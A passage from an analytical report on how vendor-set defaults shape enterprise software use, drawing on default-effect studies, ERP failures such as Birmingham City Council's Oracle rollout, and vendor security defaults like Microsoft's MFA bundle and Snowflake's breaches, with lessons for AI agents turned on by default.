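People in the default-change group could have gone back to Google after two days without penalty. Of those still using Bing at the end, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all the results and estimated that switching costs were negligible but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive, meaning they never got round to thinking about the choice.

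GitHub has considered a forced choice, in which administrators must pick a setting because there is no default. This would reach inattentive administrators, but it might change few outcomes, because administrators who have never used an agent would have to guess whether it was any good. Vendors could fairly reply that customers can find out once the agent is turned on.

Allcott and colleagues simulated making Bing the default search engine in every browser. Its market share would rise by 39 percentage points, but the change would cost users the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many who strongly preferred Google would fail to switch back. They also simulated a compromise in which browsers started with Bing and later asked users to choose. Google's share would fall by 15 points, and users would lose almost nothing. A software vendor could copy this compromise by running a feature as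 a trial and then switching it off unless the administrator asked to keep it.

A two-week trial would suit a feature that drafts text or answers questions. It is a much worse idea for an agent that can change records, because wrong entries in the accounts can do lasting harm, unlike mediocre search results. An agent could still run in a trial if it only proposed changes and a person made them.

The experiment is also a limited guide to how administrators behave. Its participants were survey takers, better educated and richer than the average American, with little at stake beyond their own convenience. They also knew their default had changed, because they had agreed to it. An administrator who never opens the Message Center doesn't know there is anything to reverse, so inattention could easily be a bigger problem in small companies than it was in the experiment.

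### Do organisations behave differently?

All these studies are about individuals acting for themselves. A large company has more to lose, and it has security specialists, a procurement department and lawyers. It may also test a change before its staff see it. Judging by the experiments by White et al., a default that gets this kind of attention would probably have little or no effect.

It is difficult to get organisations to examine a changed default, because procurement and legal reviews tend to begin with a purchase or a new contract, and default changes usually come in the middle of an existing one. When Microsoft brought Claude under its own contracts, for example, customers no longer had to accept separate terms, so their lawyers no longer had that obvious reason to review the change.

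Organisations can also be slower to act than individuals, because more people have to agree to a change. Administrators who switch off a popular feature will get complaints from colleagues, but if they leave it on, they can say that the vendor chose the setting. The company gets most of the benefit of a careful decision while the administrator does the extra work, so even a conscientious administrator may leave the default in place.

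There is some evidence that defaults influence experts too. Simmons and colleagues mention a medical study in which defaults had large effects on whether doctors prescribed generic drugs, and doctors know much more about drugs than most employees know about pension funds. Doctors make these choices many times a day, under time pressure, which is more like an employee approving an agent's drafts than an administrator deciding once for the whole company.

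Rao and Simonov studied how firms responded to public evidence that a form of advertising didn't work. In widely reported experiments, economists working with eBay had found that the company gained almost nothing by paying for adverts on searches for its own name. Among firms in a similar position, with no competitors advertising on their brand name, an estimated 11% stopped after the results became public. Firms also didn't start running more experiments of their own, even though the eBay experiments had been easy and valuable. Rao and Simonov discuss a conflict of interest as a possible reason, since the employees who manage the advertising may not gain from learning that it doesn't work. The study shows inertia in organisations with specialists and money at stake, but the firms had chosen the practice themselves, so it isn't evidence about defaults as such.

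### What administrators leave unchanged

One study of software that organisations run examined customers' configurations of a commercial storage system and open-source programs. It Will Never Work in Theory (2016), a site that summarises software research, reports that a majority of users had set only 6.1% to 16.7% of the available parameters, depending on the program. More than 90% of users had set a smaller group, 1.8% to 7.8% of the total. Up to 54.1% of the parameters were ones that hardly anyone ever set.

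This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of administrators, and it fits the prediction from effort quite well because they change a few settings and leave the rest. But it doesn't show neglect, since many parameters exist for rare situations and most customers are right to ignore them. The parameters that almost everyone sets probably include some that the software can't run without, such as the address of a server. An AI agent's settings are different because the software runs perfectly well if nobody touches them, so administrators don't get an error message drawing their attention to them, as they would with a missing server address.

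An older, more informal count suggests that people will keep even a default that puts their own work at risk. The usability firm UIE asked Microsoft Word users to send in their settings files, and several hundred did. *Do users change their settings?* (2011) reports that fewer than 5% had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Automatic saving was off by default in that version of Word, so nearly all of them would have lost unsaved work in a crash. The respondents were individual users, not administrators, and they weren't a random sample. Still, they stood to lose their own work, which should have made them more likely to change the default than a company administrator whose decision puts someone else's work at risk.

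Administrators also vary widely in skill. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) describes how cloud computing brought in many semi-professional and non-professional administrators with limited expertise and little interest in managing systems. The paper criticises configuration by text file, which relies on the person editing the file to understand what each option does. Enterprise platforms now offer pages with switches and short descriptions, which are easier to use. But an office manager can't tell from a switch labelled with an AI company's name what data will leave the organisation or which approval will no longer be required.

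None of these studies observed administrators deciding whether to keep an AI agent that a vendor had switched on, and there is so little research on firms that any percentage would be a guess. Most small customers will probably keep the default, since they have the least time and expertise, and the experiments also suggest this. Large companies are much harder to predict. Counting tenants would also be most misleading for large companies, because one administrator can switch an agent off for a hundred thousand employees, or leave it on for all of them by failing to notice it.

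## What did ERP rollouts show about who controls business software?

Large companies began replacing their own software with ERP packages in the 1990s, so they have run on settings chosen by vendors for about thirty years. Vendors sold the packages partly on the "best practices" built into them. A company that installed one also adopted the vendor's way of processing orders and closing the books, and usually paid consultants to help change its work to match. Several of these projects failed at great expense, and auditors and reporters examined some of the failures closely. Those cases are the nearest precedent for an AI agent that a vendor designs and a customer is responsible for.

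### How the vendor came to define "best"

Before ERP, a big company might have had separate systems for each factory, office and department, with clerks retyping data from one into another. Owens Corning, a US maker of building materials, had 211 systems. An ERP package replaced such systems with one database. It also spared companies from repairing old programs that might fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits.

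Davenport (1998) reported in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System* that SAP's sales grew from under $500 million in 1992 to about $3.3 billion in 1997. By 1998, roughly 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue had installed an ERP system. In some industries, including petrochemicals and personal computers, almost every company was installing the same SAP package.

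Before ERP, companies decided how they wanted to work, then bought software and rewrote large parts of it to match. ERP packages were too complex to rewrite this way, so companies usually changed how they worked to fit the software. Vendors tried to build in good practice, but as Davenport put it, "it is the vendor, not the customer, that is defining what 'best' means".

Customers could configure the software, but only by choosing among options the vendor had provided. SAP's package had more than 3,000 configuration tables, which set things like how to value stock, and Dell spent over a year going through them. One company's new system didn't let it give its most important clients goods already set aside for someone else, as it had done before. Another company had always tracked revenue by both product and region, and now had to pick one.

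Consultants made many of these choices with or for the customer. Davenport estimated that businesses spent $10 billion a year on the systems and probably as much again on related consulting. Elf Atochem North America, a chemicals company that Davenport held up as a model, needed nine outside consultants, far fewer than usual, because it staffed the project mainly with its own people.

Executives often welcomed the loss of choice. One executive at a semiconductor company planned to use SAP as "a battering ram" against a culture the executive considered too autonomous. So head offices gained control over their departments while vendors gained influence over head offices. Davenport had studied more than 50 businesses but described selected cases and gave no failure rate, so the article is good evidence of how control moved but weak evidence of how often this did harm.

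### What didn't fit in Singapore's hospitals

Researchers soon began listing the gaps between packages and the organisations that bought them. Soh and colleagues (2000), in *Enterprise Resource Planning*, studied public hospitals in Singapore. Seven of them, with 81% of the country's hospital beds, had independently chosen the same package. The researchers reviewed one hospital's project documents, interviewed its team and followed each "misfit" until someone had dealt with it.

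Some misfits concerned data. The package allowed 30 characters for a first name, and the hospital couldn't extend the field without altering the software's core. Others concerned how the package processed work. Its designers had assumed a Western system in which insurers or governments pay most bills, so it handled complicated insurance claims well but couldn't handle a patient paying at the counter or in instalments.

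Missing reports were the most common problem. Patients in Singapore's public hospitals choose between rooms with one bed and rooms with six or more, and the government pays a larger subsidy for rooms with more beds. The standard reports did not include "bed class", which the hospitals needed to claim the subsidy. The hospitals paid the vendor to extract the raw data so that their staff could build the reports.

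The most important misfits for oversight were missing checks. Soh and colleagues found that a package could lack a validation step the hospital's managers wanted, and that work carried on normally without it. Staff would notice a missing payment screen on the first morning, but a missing check can go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

The hospital solved most problems with workarounds that the package's existing options allowed, such as putting a patient's national identity number in a field meant for something else. These usually meant that staff had to go through extra screens or that the hospital lost some of the system's own checks. Customising the package thoroughly would have avoided this, but the hospital left the source code alone because changes were expensive and would complicate every later upgrade. For essential functions that the package lacked, it had add-on programs built,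 but a new version of the package might remove the points where they connected.

Soh and colleagues blamed much of this on a gap in knowledge. Users knew how the hospital worked, the vendor knew the package, and the IT department knew the existing systems. The vendor described its best practices too generally to reveal the problems in advance, and one executive said the hospital had needed to go "down two or three levels".

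The hospitals also gained from the vendor's ideas. One manager said the system had forced the hospital to learn what each of its services cost, and that the hospital would have taken longer to do this alone. The study covers one hospital in detail at an early stage, so it can't show whether the gains outweighed the lost checks.

### Change the software or change the firm

A company whose ERP system didn't fit its business could change the software, change how the business worked, or put up with the mismatch. Each option was expensive for a large company. Davenport put the typical cost for such a company to install an ERP system at between $50 million and more than $500 million.

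Compaq, then a large computer maker, wrote its own programs for forecasting demand and handling orders because it expected to compete on those tasks, even though this cost considerably more than using the vendor's modules. Hewlett-Packard let each division set up SAP in its own way, and its managers expected to spend well over a billion dollars. Air Products and Chemicals looked at what its competitors were installing and decided not to buy an ERP system, because its old systems were adequate and the cost might have forced it to raise prices.

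Elf Atochem did the opposite and changed the firm. It combined departments that had worked separately in twelve business units, created a new job to connect sales with production, and installed the system one unit at a time. When the second unit found that the setup couldn't handle bulk shipments, the team added support for them before continuing. When Davenport wrote, nine of the twelve units were running the system and the project was ahead of schedule and under budget, but most of the expected savings were still to come.

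The German discount supermarket chain Lidl shows what can happen when a company insists on its own method. In 2011 it began replacing its in-house stock system with one based on SAP's retail software. The standard software valued stock at its retail price, but Lidl had always used the purchase price and had the software altered to match. In July 2018 the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Lidl had abandoned the project after spending about €500 million and introducing the system in only a few of its smaller markets. Lidl told its staff that it couldn't reach the original goals at a reasonable cost.

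Lidl is privately owned and published no audit of the project, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money went on that one decision. The valuation method may be too simple an explanation for what happened over seven years. But Lidl was at least able to stop the project and return to its old system, which was still running in most of its shops.

### Birmingham adopts, then adapts

Birmingham City Council, the largest local authority in Europe, had used and customised SAP since the late 1990s. In 2019 it decided to replace SAP with Oracle Fusion, a cloud ERP system. It planned to "adopt, not adapt", which meant using the software as Oracle built it and changing the council's processes to match. The council hired Insight Direct, a software reseller, rather than Oracle to install the system. Insight Direct worked with Evosys, which specialised in setting up Oracle's products.

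Computer Weekly's *Auditor*, which describes a report published in February 2025 by the council's external auditor, Grant Thornton, says the programme then dropped its principle of not altering Oracle's software and changed it to suit existing processes. One alteration was a custom tool for bank reconciliation, the routine job of matching the council's books to its bank statements.

Officials had received a "red" warning about the system before it went live on 11 April 2022. According to *Value for money and accountability* (Brackley and Leaver, 2024), a University of Sheffield report commissioned by three trade unions, the council had not tested it alongside the old one. The reconciliation tool didn't work, and staff had to investigate more than 70,000 transaction errors by hand. For two financial years, the council couldn't tell its departments how much they had spent.

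Central government sent commissioners into Birmingham City Council in October 2023. Birmingham Commissioners (2024) called the council's Oracle rollout the poorest ERP deployment they had seen and blamed the council, mainly for keeping its traditional ways of working. The council has since rebuilt the system using Oracle's standard processes. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) reports that the new version went live in August 2026 and that the programme director found no "showstopper" faults.

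The rebuild covers less than the original plan, so it is not as clear a win for adopting the vendor's processes as it looks. The council left out its schools, which had used the old SAP system, because the commissioners concluded that Oracle couldn't offer them anything similar. As in Singapore, more discipline on the customer's side would not have removed all of the misfit.

Published figures for the cost differ widely, mostly because they count different things:

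| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | £20 million | Original business case |
| March 2021 | £39 million | Budget approved before the launch |
| February 2024 | £131 million | Direct costs, including those expected up to April 2026 |
| August 2024 | £216.5 million | Direct costs plus abandoned savings and weaker tax collection |
| January 2026 | £144.4 million | Council's forecast up to 2027/28 |
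| November 2026 | £128.1 million | Spending so far on both attempts |

Brackley and Leaver's figure of £216.5 million is probably too high. It includes £69 million of savings that the council gave up on in 2023/24, on the argument that nobody could deliver savings without budget reports. But the commissioners thought the council had been bad at delivering savings for years, so it would probably have missed some of them even with working software.

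### Eighteen months without an audit trail

An audit trail records who changed what in the accounts, and when. Birmingham's new system initially had none of its audit trail functions, according to reports to the council's audit committee cited by Brackley and Leaver. Clark (2024) reported in *The Register* that the council could neither provide an audit trail nor detect fraud for 18 months, and Novaknown gives the period as more than 18 months. Counted from the launch, the gap lasted until at least October 2023, the month the commissioners arrived.

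In September 2023 the auditor wrote in *Birmingham City Council External Audit 2020-21 to 2023-24* that the council had also not put some IT security systems in place and had not adequately separated duties in the system. An employee may therefore have been able to carry out several steps of a payment alone, at a time when the council could not have traced who had done it. Brackley and Leaver describe this as a risk of fraud and don't report an actual case, but the council had disabled its best means of finding one.

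It is harder to say who was responsible. The public accounts don't name anyone who decided to leave the audit trail off, and the team may simply never have got to it. The council's steering committee approved the launch. Grant Thornton described oversight by councillors and ownership by senior officers as "absent or ineffective", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*. The auditor also found a culture in which bad news was unwelcome, and the programme's reports mentioned serious risks only in the detail, where senior readers could miss them.

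The contractors also approved the launch. Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* reports the auditor's finding that suppliers gave too little guidance and failed to raise warnings. The contractors' staff, like the council's own officers, had reasons to avoid further delay and protect reputations. The extent of the contractors' blame has not been made public, because Grant Thornton put its findings on them in a separate, legally privileged report.

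Oracle's part gets the least attention. The council could run the finances of a city of more than a million people on Oracle's software with the audit trail missing, so Oracle had left this safeguard to the customer. A vendor could block a live finance system from posting entries until logging is on. Logging takes storage, can slow a system down, and isn't needed for every field in every product, but these are weak arguments against requiring it for the main accounts of a public body.

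So the council had a duty to turn the control on but was short of people who could notice that it was off. Its contractors had that expertise. When the council left SAP, its SAP specialists left too, and it didn't replace them with people who knew Oracle. Two years after the launch, outside firms were still providing most of its Oracle skills, according to the commissioners.

### Who paid for the failure

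In October 2022, six months after the launch, the council signed certificates confirming that Insight and Evosys had completed their work, despite many known problems. When the council later challenged the work, Evosys produced the certificates. By November 2026, nobody had announced a claim, a settlement or a payment from any supplier, according to Novaknown. Oracle had won a contract worth almost £10 million to help rescue the project.

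Novaknown overstates the link between the failure and the council's £300 million of cuts and steep rise in local tax, because the council also faced rising social care costs and equal pay claims that officials had estimated at up to £760 million. Grant Thornton called the Oracle project a "contributory factor" in the council's financial position, not a fundamental one. Brackley and Leaver consider Oracle the more likely explanation and point out that nobody had audited the equal pay estimate. Grant Thornton (2024) replied that their report was significantly inaccurate about the auditor's role. Both sides have an interest, since the unions represent the staff with pay claims and Grant Thornton was defending its own work. But they agree that the software project did serious financial damage, and the council and its residents have borne nearly all of it.

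### How controls inside ERP work

Birmingham lacked controls that are standard in most finance departments. ERP systems enforce segregation of duties mainly through roles. An administrator groups the permissions for a task, such as entering suppliers' invoices, into a role and assigns roles to employees. The company also lists combinations of permissions that no one person should have, such as creating a supplier and paying it, and software checks everyone's roles against the list. A firm with two people in its accounts department can't separate every step, so the owner might check each payment against the bank statement instead.

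Roles go out of date as people change jobs. An employee who moves from purchasing to accounts often keeps the old permissions, and after a few such moves may be able to order goods, confirm that they arrived and pay for them. Companies deal with this through access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm or remove each of their staff's permissions. A manager with 400 permissions to review in a week may well approve them all without checking. Approval buttons for AI agents are unreliable for the same reason.

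Logs catch some of what roles and reviews miss. A useful log records the old value as well as the new one, and the people it covers can't edit it or turn it off. Someone also has to read it, or at least set up alerts for unusual entries, such as a change to a bank account just before a payment.

Outside auditors test whether all this works. They check who can access the system and who can change its programs, then examine particular controls. Automated controls save them a lot of work. If the software blocks every invoice that doesn't match an order, an auditor can test that rule a few times and rely on it for a million invoices. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, lets auditors carry the result over to later years without repeating the test if the control hasn't changed and the company restricts who can alter the software.

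### What Sarbanes-Oxley added

Companies had most of these controls available in the 1990s but used them unevenly. In 2002, the US Congress gave listed companies a much stronger reason to use them by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Under section 404 of the Act, managers must assess every year whether the company's controls over its financial reporting work, and publish the result. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give its own opinion. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a significant error in the accounts, the company has a "material weakness" and must tell investors.

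The Act made named people answer for the results of the settings their companies chose in SAP or Oracle, but it did not prescribe those settings. Finance directors therefore had reason to ask who could both create a supplier and pay it, and auditors had reason to check the answer. The duty did not cover software vendors. A vendor that runs a customer's finance system in the cloud usually supplies an auditor's report on its own controls, but the report also lists controls that the customer has to operate for the vendor's to be effective. A customer who files the report without reading that list may not notice that nobody is operating some of those controls.

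John Morris (2011), in the *Journal of Information Systems*, found that companies with ERP were less likely to report weaknesses in their controls over financial reporting under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He compared companies that had announced ERP projects between 1994 and 2003 with similar companies that had not. The difference held both for weaknesses that affected a whole company and for those in particular accounts.

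Less reassuringly, Joseph Brazel and Li Dang (2008), in the same journal, found that discretionary accruals grew after companies installed ERP. These accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Researchers use unusually large accruals as a sign that managers may be adjusting profits to suit themselves. The companies also published their results sooner after installing ERP.

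The two findings are compatible. Roles and matching rules mostly restrict clerks, who enter thousands of routine transactions. A finance director who changes an estimate is using authority that the system grants, and ERP gives the director faster and fuller information for doing so. Neither study is conclusive. Well-run companies may have been more likely to buy ERP, and a company that reports no weakness may have failed to find one. Large accruals can also reflect honest estimates. But together the studies suggest that software controls work best on people with little power over the software. That limit matters when a senior manager can instruct an agent directly.

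### SAP's advice and its customers' settings

Section 404 covers controls that affect a company's accounts, but many security settings get much less scrutiny. On 2 May 2019 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that new tools had made it easier to attack SAP systems with insecure settings. The tools worked where customers had not restricted which other computers and programs could connect to certain parts of SAP, and did not rely on a newly discovered flaw. An attacker might not need a password to get in this way.

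SAP had long known about the problem and told Reuters that it had published guidance on the correct settings in 2009 and 2013. The security company Onapsis estimated that 90% of the affected systems were still not properly protected and that as many as 50,000 companies could be at risk. Onapsis sells protection for SAP systems, and its figure included many systems that an outsider couldn't reach without first getting into the company's network. CISA cited about 900 systems in the US that were exposed directly to the internet.

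Even if Onapsis was badly wrong, a great many customers had not acted on advice that was up to ten years old. Some had probably never seen it. Others had reason to hesitate, because before restricting connections they had to list every program that legitimately used them, and missing one could stop deliveries or payroll. An administrator had to risk an immediate, visible failure in order to guard against a problem that might never occur.

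SAP was also in a difficult position. Many customers ran the software on their own machines, where SAP couldn't change a setting directly, and forcing the change through an update would have broken some of their connections. Vendors of cloud software have fewer excuses, since they run the system themselves and can often see which connections a customer uses. The SAP case shows that publishing good advice left most of the work undone. There is separate evidence on whether customers are safer when vendors do impose such settings.

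### How far the comparison with agents holds

ERP software follows fixed rules, so an auditor can rely on a few tests of each rule. An AI agent may treat two identical invoices differently, and its behaviour can change whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model. An auditor therefore can't rely on last year's test of an agent and would have to sample its work throughout the year, much as they would check a new employee's.

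Auditors can still test the fixed rules around an agent, such as the second approval for changed bank details, as they did before, whatever model the agent runs on. This is a good reason to build the most important limits into the platform rather than the agent's instructions. Existing role checks need some rethinking, though, because they count an employee and an agent acting on that employee's instructions as two separate users.

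Organizations may also adopt agents with less deliberation than ERP systems. Elf Atochem's whole board reviewed its ERP plans, and even Birmingham had a business case, a steering committee and a formal decision to launch. An agent feature that turns on by default after four weeks' notice may involve none of these. The difference is limited, because cloud ERP systems also receive regular updates, and Birmingham's committee had years to prepare and still approved a bad launch. But its formal decision left a record, from which the auditor could later work out who had approved the system and what they had known. If an agent turns on because an administrator did nothing, there may be no decision to examine.

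Agents should cause fewer problems than ERP in some respects. A company can switch an agent off in minutes, while Birmingham needed more than four years to replace its failed system with a working one. Agents may also reduce misfits, since a customer can describe an unusual practice in ordinary language instead of paying for custom code. A hospital could tell an agent about its bed classes, but it would then have to check that the agent applied them correctly every time. It wouldn't need to do that with a report that a programmer had built and tested.

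The lesson about optional safeguards applies almost unchanged to AI agents. Birmingham's finance system ran without an audit trail, and SAP's customers worked for years with open connections, because the software did its job without the control. An agent that processes invoices will also work without a second approval for changed bank details, so customers will probably leave that out too unless the vendor insists or someone outside the company checks. For listed companies in the US, section 404 already requires such a check where an agent's work affects the accounts, since the law covers the controls whether a person or a program makes the entry. Small private firms have no equivalent, and neither do agents that only handle email or staff records.

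Customers can also lose the ability to go back. Lidl could return to its old system because it still had one. Birmingham's council had let its SAP specialists go before anyone there understood the replacement. A company that hands its invoices to an agent and then cuts its accounts staff can still turn the agent off, but after a year or two it may have nobody left who can do the work by hand or who knows the suppliers well enough to notice the agent's mistakes.

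## Do vendors' security defaults protect better than customers' own settings?

SAP advised its customers for ten years to close risky connections, and many never did. Other vendors have changed their customers' settings themselves. These changes come closest to testing whether vendor control protects better than customer control, although nobody designed them as experiments.

| Safeguard | Setting before | Who had to act | What the vendor changed |
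|---|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity at sign-in, Microsoft | Optional | Administrator | On by default in new tenants from October 2019, and in many older ones from 2022 |
| Block on small programs (macros) in Office files, Microsoft | Macros off, but one click ran them | Employee opening the file | Macros from the internet blocked by default in 2022 |
| Limits on who can read a web portal's data, Microsoft Power Apps | Off | Developer of the portal | On by default in new portals from August 2021 |
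| Second proof of identity at sign-in, Snowflake | Optional | Each user | On by default in new accounts from October 2024, with a general requirement planned for 2026 |
| Limits on outside apps, Salesforce | Users could connect apps that no administrator had installed | Administrator | Such apps blocked for most users from September 2025 |

### Signing in with a second proof of identity

If an account needs only a password, anyone who steals the password can get in. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) also requires something the user has, usually a phone that receives a code or prompt. Microsoft began offering MFA to organisations in 2014, but administrators had to turn it on. Microsoft later admitted it had been "less successful than we'd like" at getting customers to do so. The Register (2020) reported that customers also had to pay extra for finer control over when MFA applied.

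In October 2019 Microsoft began switching on security defaults, a free bundle of settings, in new tenants. The bundle requires multi-factor authentication and blocks older sign-in methods that don't support it. Petri's *How to Enable Security Defaults in Azure Active Directory* reported early on that five thousand existing tenants had chosen to turn it on. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reported that by May 2022 it covered more than 30 million organisations, most of which had left it on. The two figures come from different dates and different groups of tenants, so their ratio doesn't measure the default's effect. But it seems very unlikely that close to 30 million organisations would have turned the bundle on themselves.

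Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, also wrote that these organisations suffered 80% less compromise than tenants overall. This figure comes closest to measuring the effect of the default itself, but the comparison is weak. Tenants with the default were mostly new, and a new tenant with three users has fewer forgotten accounts for attackers to find than an old tenant with thousands of users. The announcement doesn't mention any adjustment for age or size.

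The evidence on MFA itself is better. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts that Microsoft had flagged for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed the logs of a sample to judge which accounts attackers had entered. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to scale up these counts, a method epidemiologists use for underreported events. They estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a rate 99.22% lower.

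The study did not assign MFA to accounts at random, and organisations that turned it on probably had more careful staff and better security in other ways, which would explain some of the difference. All six authors worked at Microsoft, which sells the product. A second test in the same paper partly addresses the differences between organisations. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks, and good password habits can't explain that, because the attackers already had the passwords. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's app.

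MFA works very well, and the default put it in place in many organisations that would probably have gone without it. Nobody has measured how many break-ins this prevented, but the number is almost certainly large.

In 2022 Microsoft extended the default to older tenants that had never changed a security setting, starting with those that weren't using the older sign-in methods and so would be disrupted least. Their administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it. Microsoft later used much the same procedure for Claude in Europe, where it also treated a customer's silence as agreement. The procedure is easier to defend for the security default because that change restricted access instead of expanding it.

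Microsoft also stopped relying on its own staff to follow its MFA policy. After an attack by Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, Microsoft (2024) reported that its systems now enforced MFA automatically. If a written policy wasn't enough at the vendor itself, it is unlikely to be enough at a small firm with no IT team.

### Macros and what attackers did next

Many companies automate their spreadsheets with macros, small programs inside Office documents that criminals also use to install malware. Macros were already off by default when *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) appeared, but attackers got round this by sending documents that looked like invoices, for example, with fake warnings urging the reader to click "Enable content". The safeguard therefore depended on employees not clicking.

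In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files that Windows had marked as coming from the internet, so users could no longer turn them on with an easy click. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the email security company Proofpoint, reported that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns using the main type of macro at the start of that period and about 21 at the end, according to Computer Weekly.

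TechRadar's *Microsoft blocked malicious macros, but hackers have found another way* reported that over roughly the same period, attackers' use of container files, which bundle other files together, rose by about 175%, and their use of Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675%. Attackers favored containers because they could hide that the document inside came from the internet, so the block didn't apply to it.

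Some of the fall came before most users had the new block. Microsoft had announced its plans in October 2021 and February 2022, and attackers seem to have started looking for alternatives straight away. Proofpoint also counted the methods attackers chose, not the computers they infected, and an attacker who switched from macros to shortcut files may have done just as much damage.

Something similar happened next with OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM's security researchers saw large malware campaigns using OneNote attachments in the first three months of 2023. These had almost disappeared by the time Microsoft blocked dangerous files inside OneNote documents in April, and IBM thought the block was the likely reason. Disk images, a popular way to package malware the year before, also became rare, probably because email filters had got better at catching them.

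Although attackers adapted, the blocks forced them to keep rebuilding their campaigns, sometimes after only a few months. A single customer can't do that, because no criminal redesigns a campaign when one firm turns off macros. When Microsoft blocks macros for nearly everyone, the old method is no longer profitable. Because attackers adapt, though, a vendor has to keep responding, and the results of any one change will look better in the first year than they do later.

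### The wrong default in Power Apps

A vendor's default can also put customers at risk. Power Apps is a Microsoft tool for building business applications with little programming, including web portals for customers or the public. A developer could switch on a feed that let other software read a list of data from the portal. Unless the developer also ticked a box on a different tab, anyone who found the web address could read the list without signing in.

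The security company UpGuard found 47 organisations exposing personal information this way, 38 million records in total (*By Design*, 2021). The state of Indiana exposed Covid-19 records on almost 750,000 people, and the haulage company J.B. Hunt exposed more than 250,000 numbers in the format of US Social Security numbers.

UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June 2021. Five days later, Microsoft closed the case because it considered the behaviour "by design". Microsoft's documentation warned developers that such lists could be public, but several government bodies had reviewed the security of their portals without noticing the problem. Some groups at Microsoft had also left personal data open, including 332,000 payroll contacts on one portal.

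Forrester's *Our Take On The Microsoft Power Apps Portals Data Leak* argued that IT teams had built most of the affected portals. Power Apps also lets people without much training build software, but a beginner would be unlikely to switch on that kind of feed, which was part of Forrester's reasoning. Forrester inferred this from the type of project, so it isn't certain, but the list of organisations makes it plausible. A clearer warning might have helped a few of these teams, but changing the default meant that a developer who forgot the second box would end up with a private list instead of a public one.

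Microsoft made that change for new portals in August and released a tool for checking old ones. By then, UpGuard told Wired, the vast majority of the affected portals, including all those with sensitive data, were no longer public (SiliconANGLE, 2021). The new default explains little of this, because UpGuard had spent weeks emailing and phoning the owners. Counting exposed lists in portals built after the change would be a much better test of the default.

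Exposed data also isn't necessarily stolen. Indiana eventually established that only UpGuard had taken its data, but it had to get the access logs from Microsoft to do so.

The case makes it harder to compare vendors' defaults with customers' own settings, because most of the affected customers hadn't decided to publish their data. They had kept Microsoft's setting, often without knowing it was there. Even when a vendor leaves a safeguard to its customers, its default determines what happens to those who do nothing.

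### Shared responsibility and the Snowflake thefts

Cloud contracts usually divide security between the vendor and the customer, an arrangement known as shared responsibility. The vendor protects the data centres, network and software, while the customer protects its own data by managing who has access and choosing the right settings. Much of this is sensible, since only the customer knows when an employee has left and should lose access.

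The customer takes on responsibility for a whole area of security rather than an agreed list of settings. If the vendor adds a setting two years into the contract, the customer is responsible for that one too. The customer may never come across it, because the software works whether or not anyone configures it. Weinert acknowledged that many organisations didn't know Microsoft's optional protections existed. Under shared responsibility, a break-in that MFA would have stopped could still count as the customer's failure.

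Snowflake, whose cloud service stores and analyses companies' data, gave its customers even less control. Administrators could not make their staff use MFA, so each user decided whether to enrol, as a security specialist told CIO Dive. Between April and June 2024, thieves signed in with stolen passwords and copied data belonging to about 165 organisations. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, traced the passwords to malware on computers that didn't belong to Snowflake, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Thieves had stolen some of the passwords as early as 2020.

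Mandiant found that the affected customers had not changed old passwords, turned on MFA or restricted sign-ins to trusted locations, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Snowflake pointed out that nobody had breached its own systems, but its customers' administrators had no way to require MFA, the most obvious means of preventing the thefts. They could have restricted sign-in locations and asked every employee to enrol in MFA, but a company with several hundred users can't be confident that all of them will do as asked.

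Customers have paid for some of the damage. The car parts retailer Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and the department store group Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). But the contracts may not fully protect Snowflake. A common allegation, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's summary of the litigation, is that shared responsibility makes Snowflake jointly responsible with its customers. In October 2025 the court let negligence claims against the company go ahead, Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reported.

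In July 2024, Snowflake let administrators require MFA, and in October it made MFA the default for people in new accounts. It first planned to block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives October 2026 as the final date, more than two years after the thefts, and still exempts trial and "reader" accounts.

The announcements don't include a comparison of thefts before and after each stage, so the case is good evidence that the optional control failed but much weaker evidence about whether its replacement works. Meyer and colleagues' results are the best reason to expect the replacement to work, because their second test covered leaked passwords, which are what the thieves used.

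One reasonable objection to leaving security settings to vendors is that too much vendor accountability could weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility, as an executive at the security company Cyble told CIO Dive. Snowflake can require MFA from everyone, but it can't list each customer's trusted locations because it doesn't know where the customer's staff work. A customer who assumes the vendor has dealt with security may never list them.

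### Connected apps and stolen tokens

MFA checks people when they sign in. A program that connects to a platform usually uses a token instead, a digital key that the platform issues once someone has approved the connection. The program can then read or change data for months without another MFA check. AI agents from outside companies often connect this way, so tokens are more relevant to agents than passwords are.

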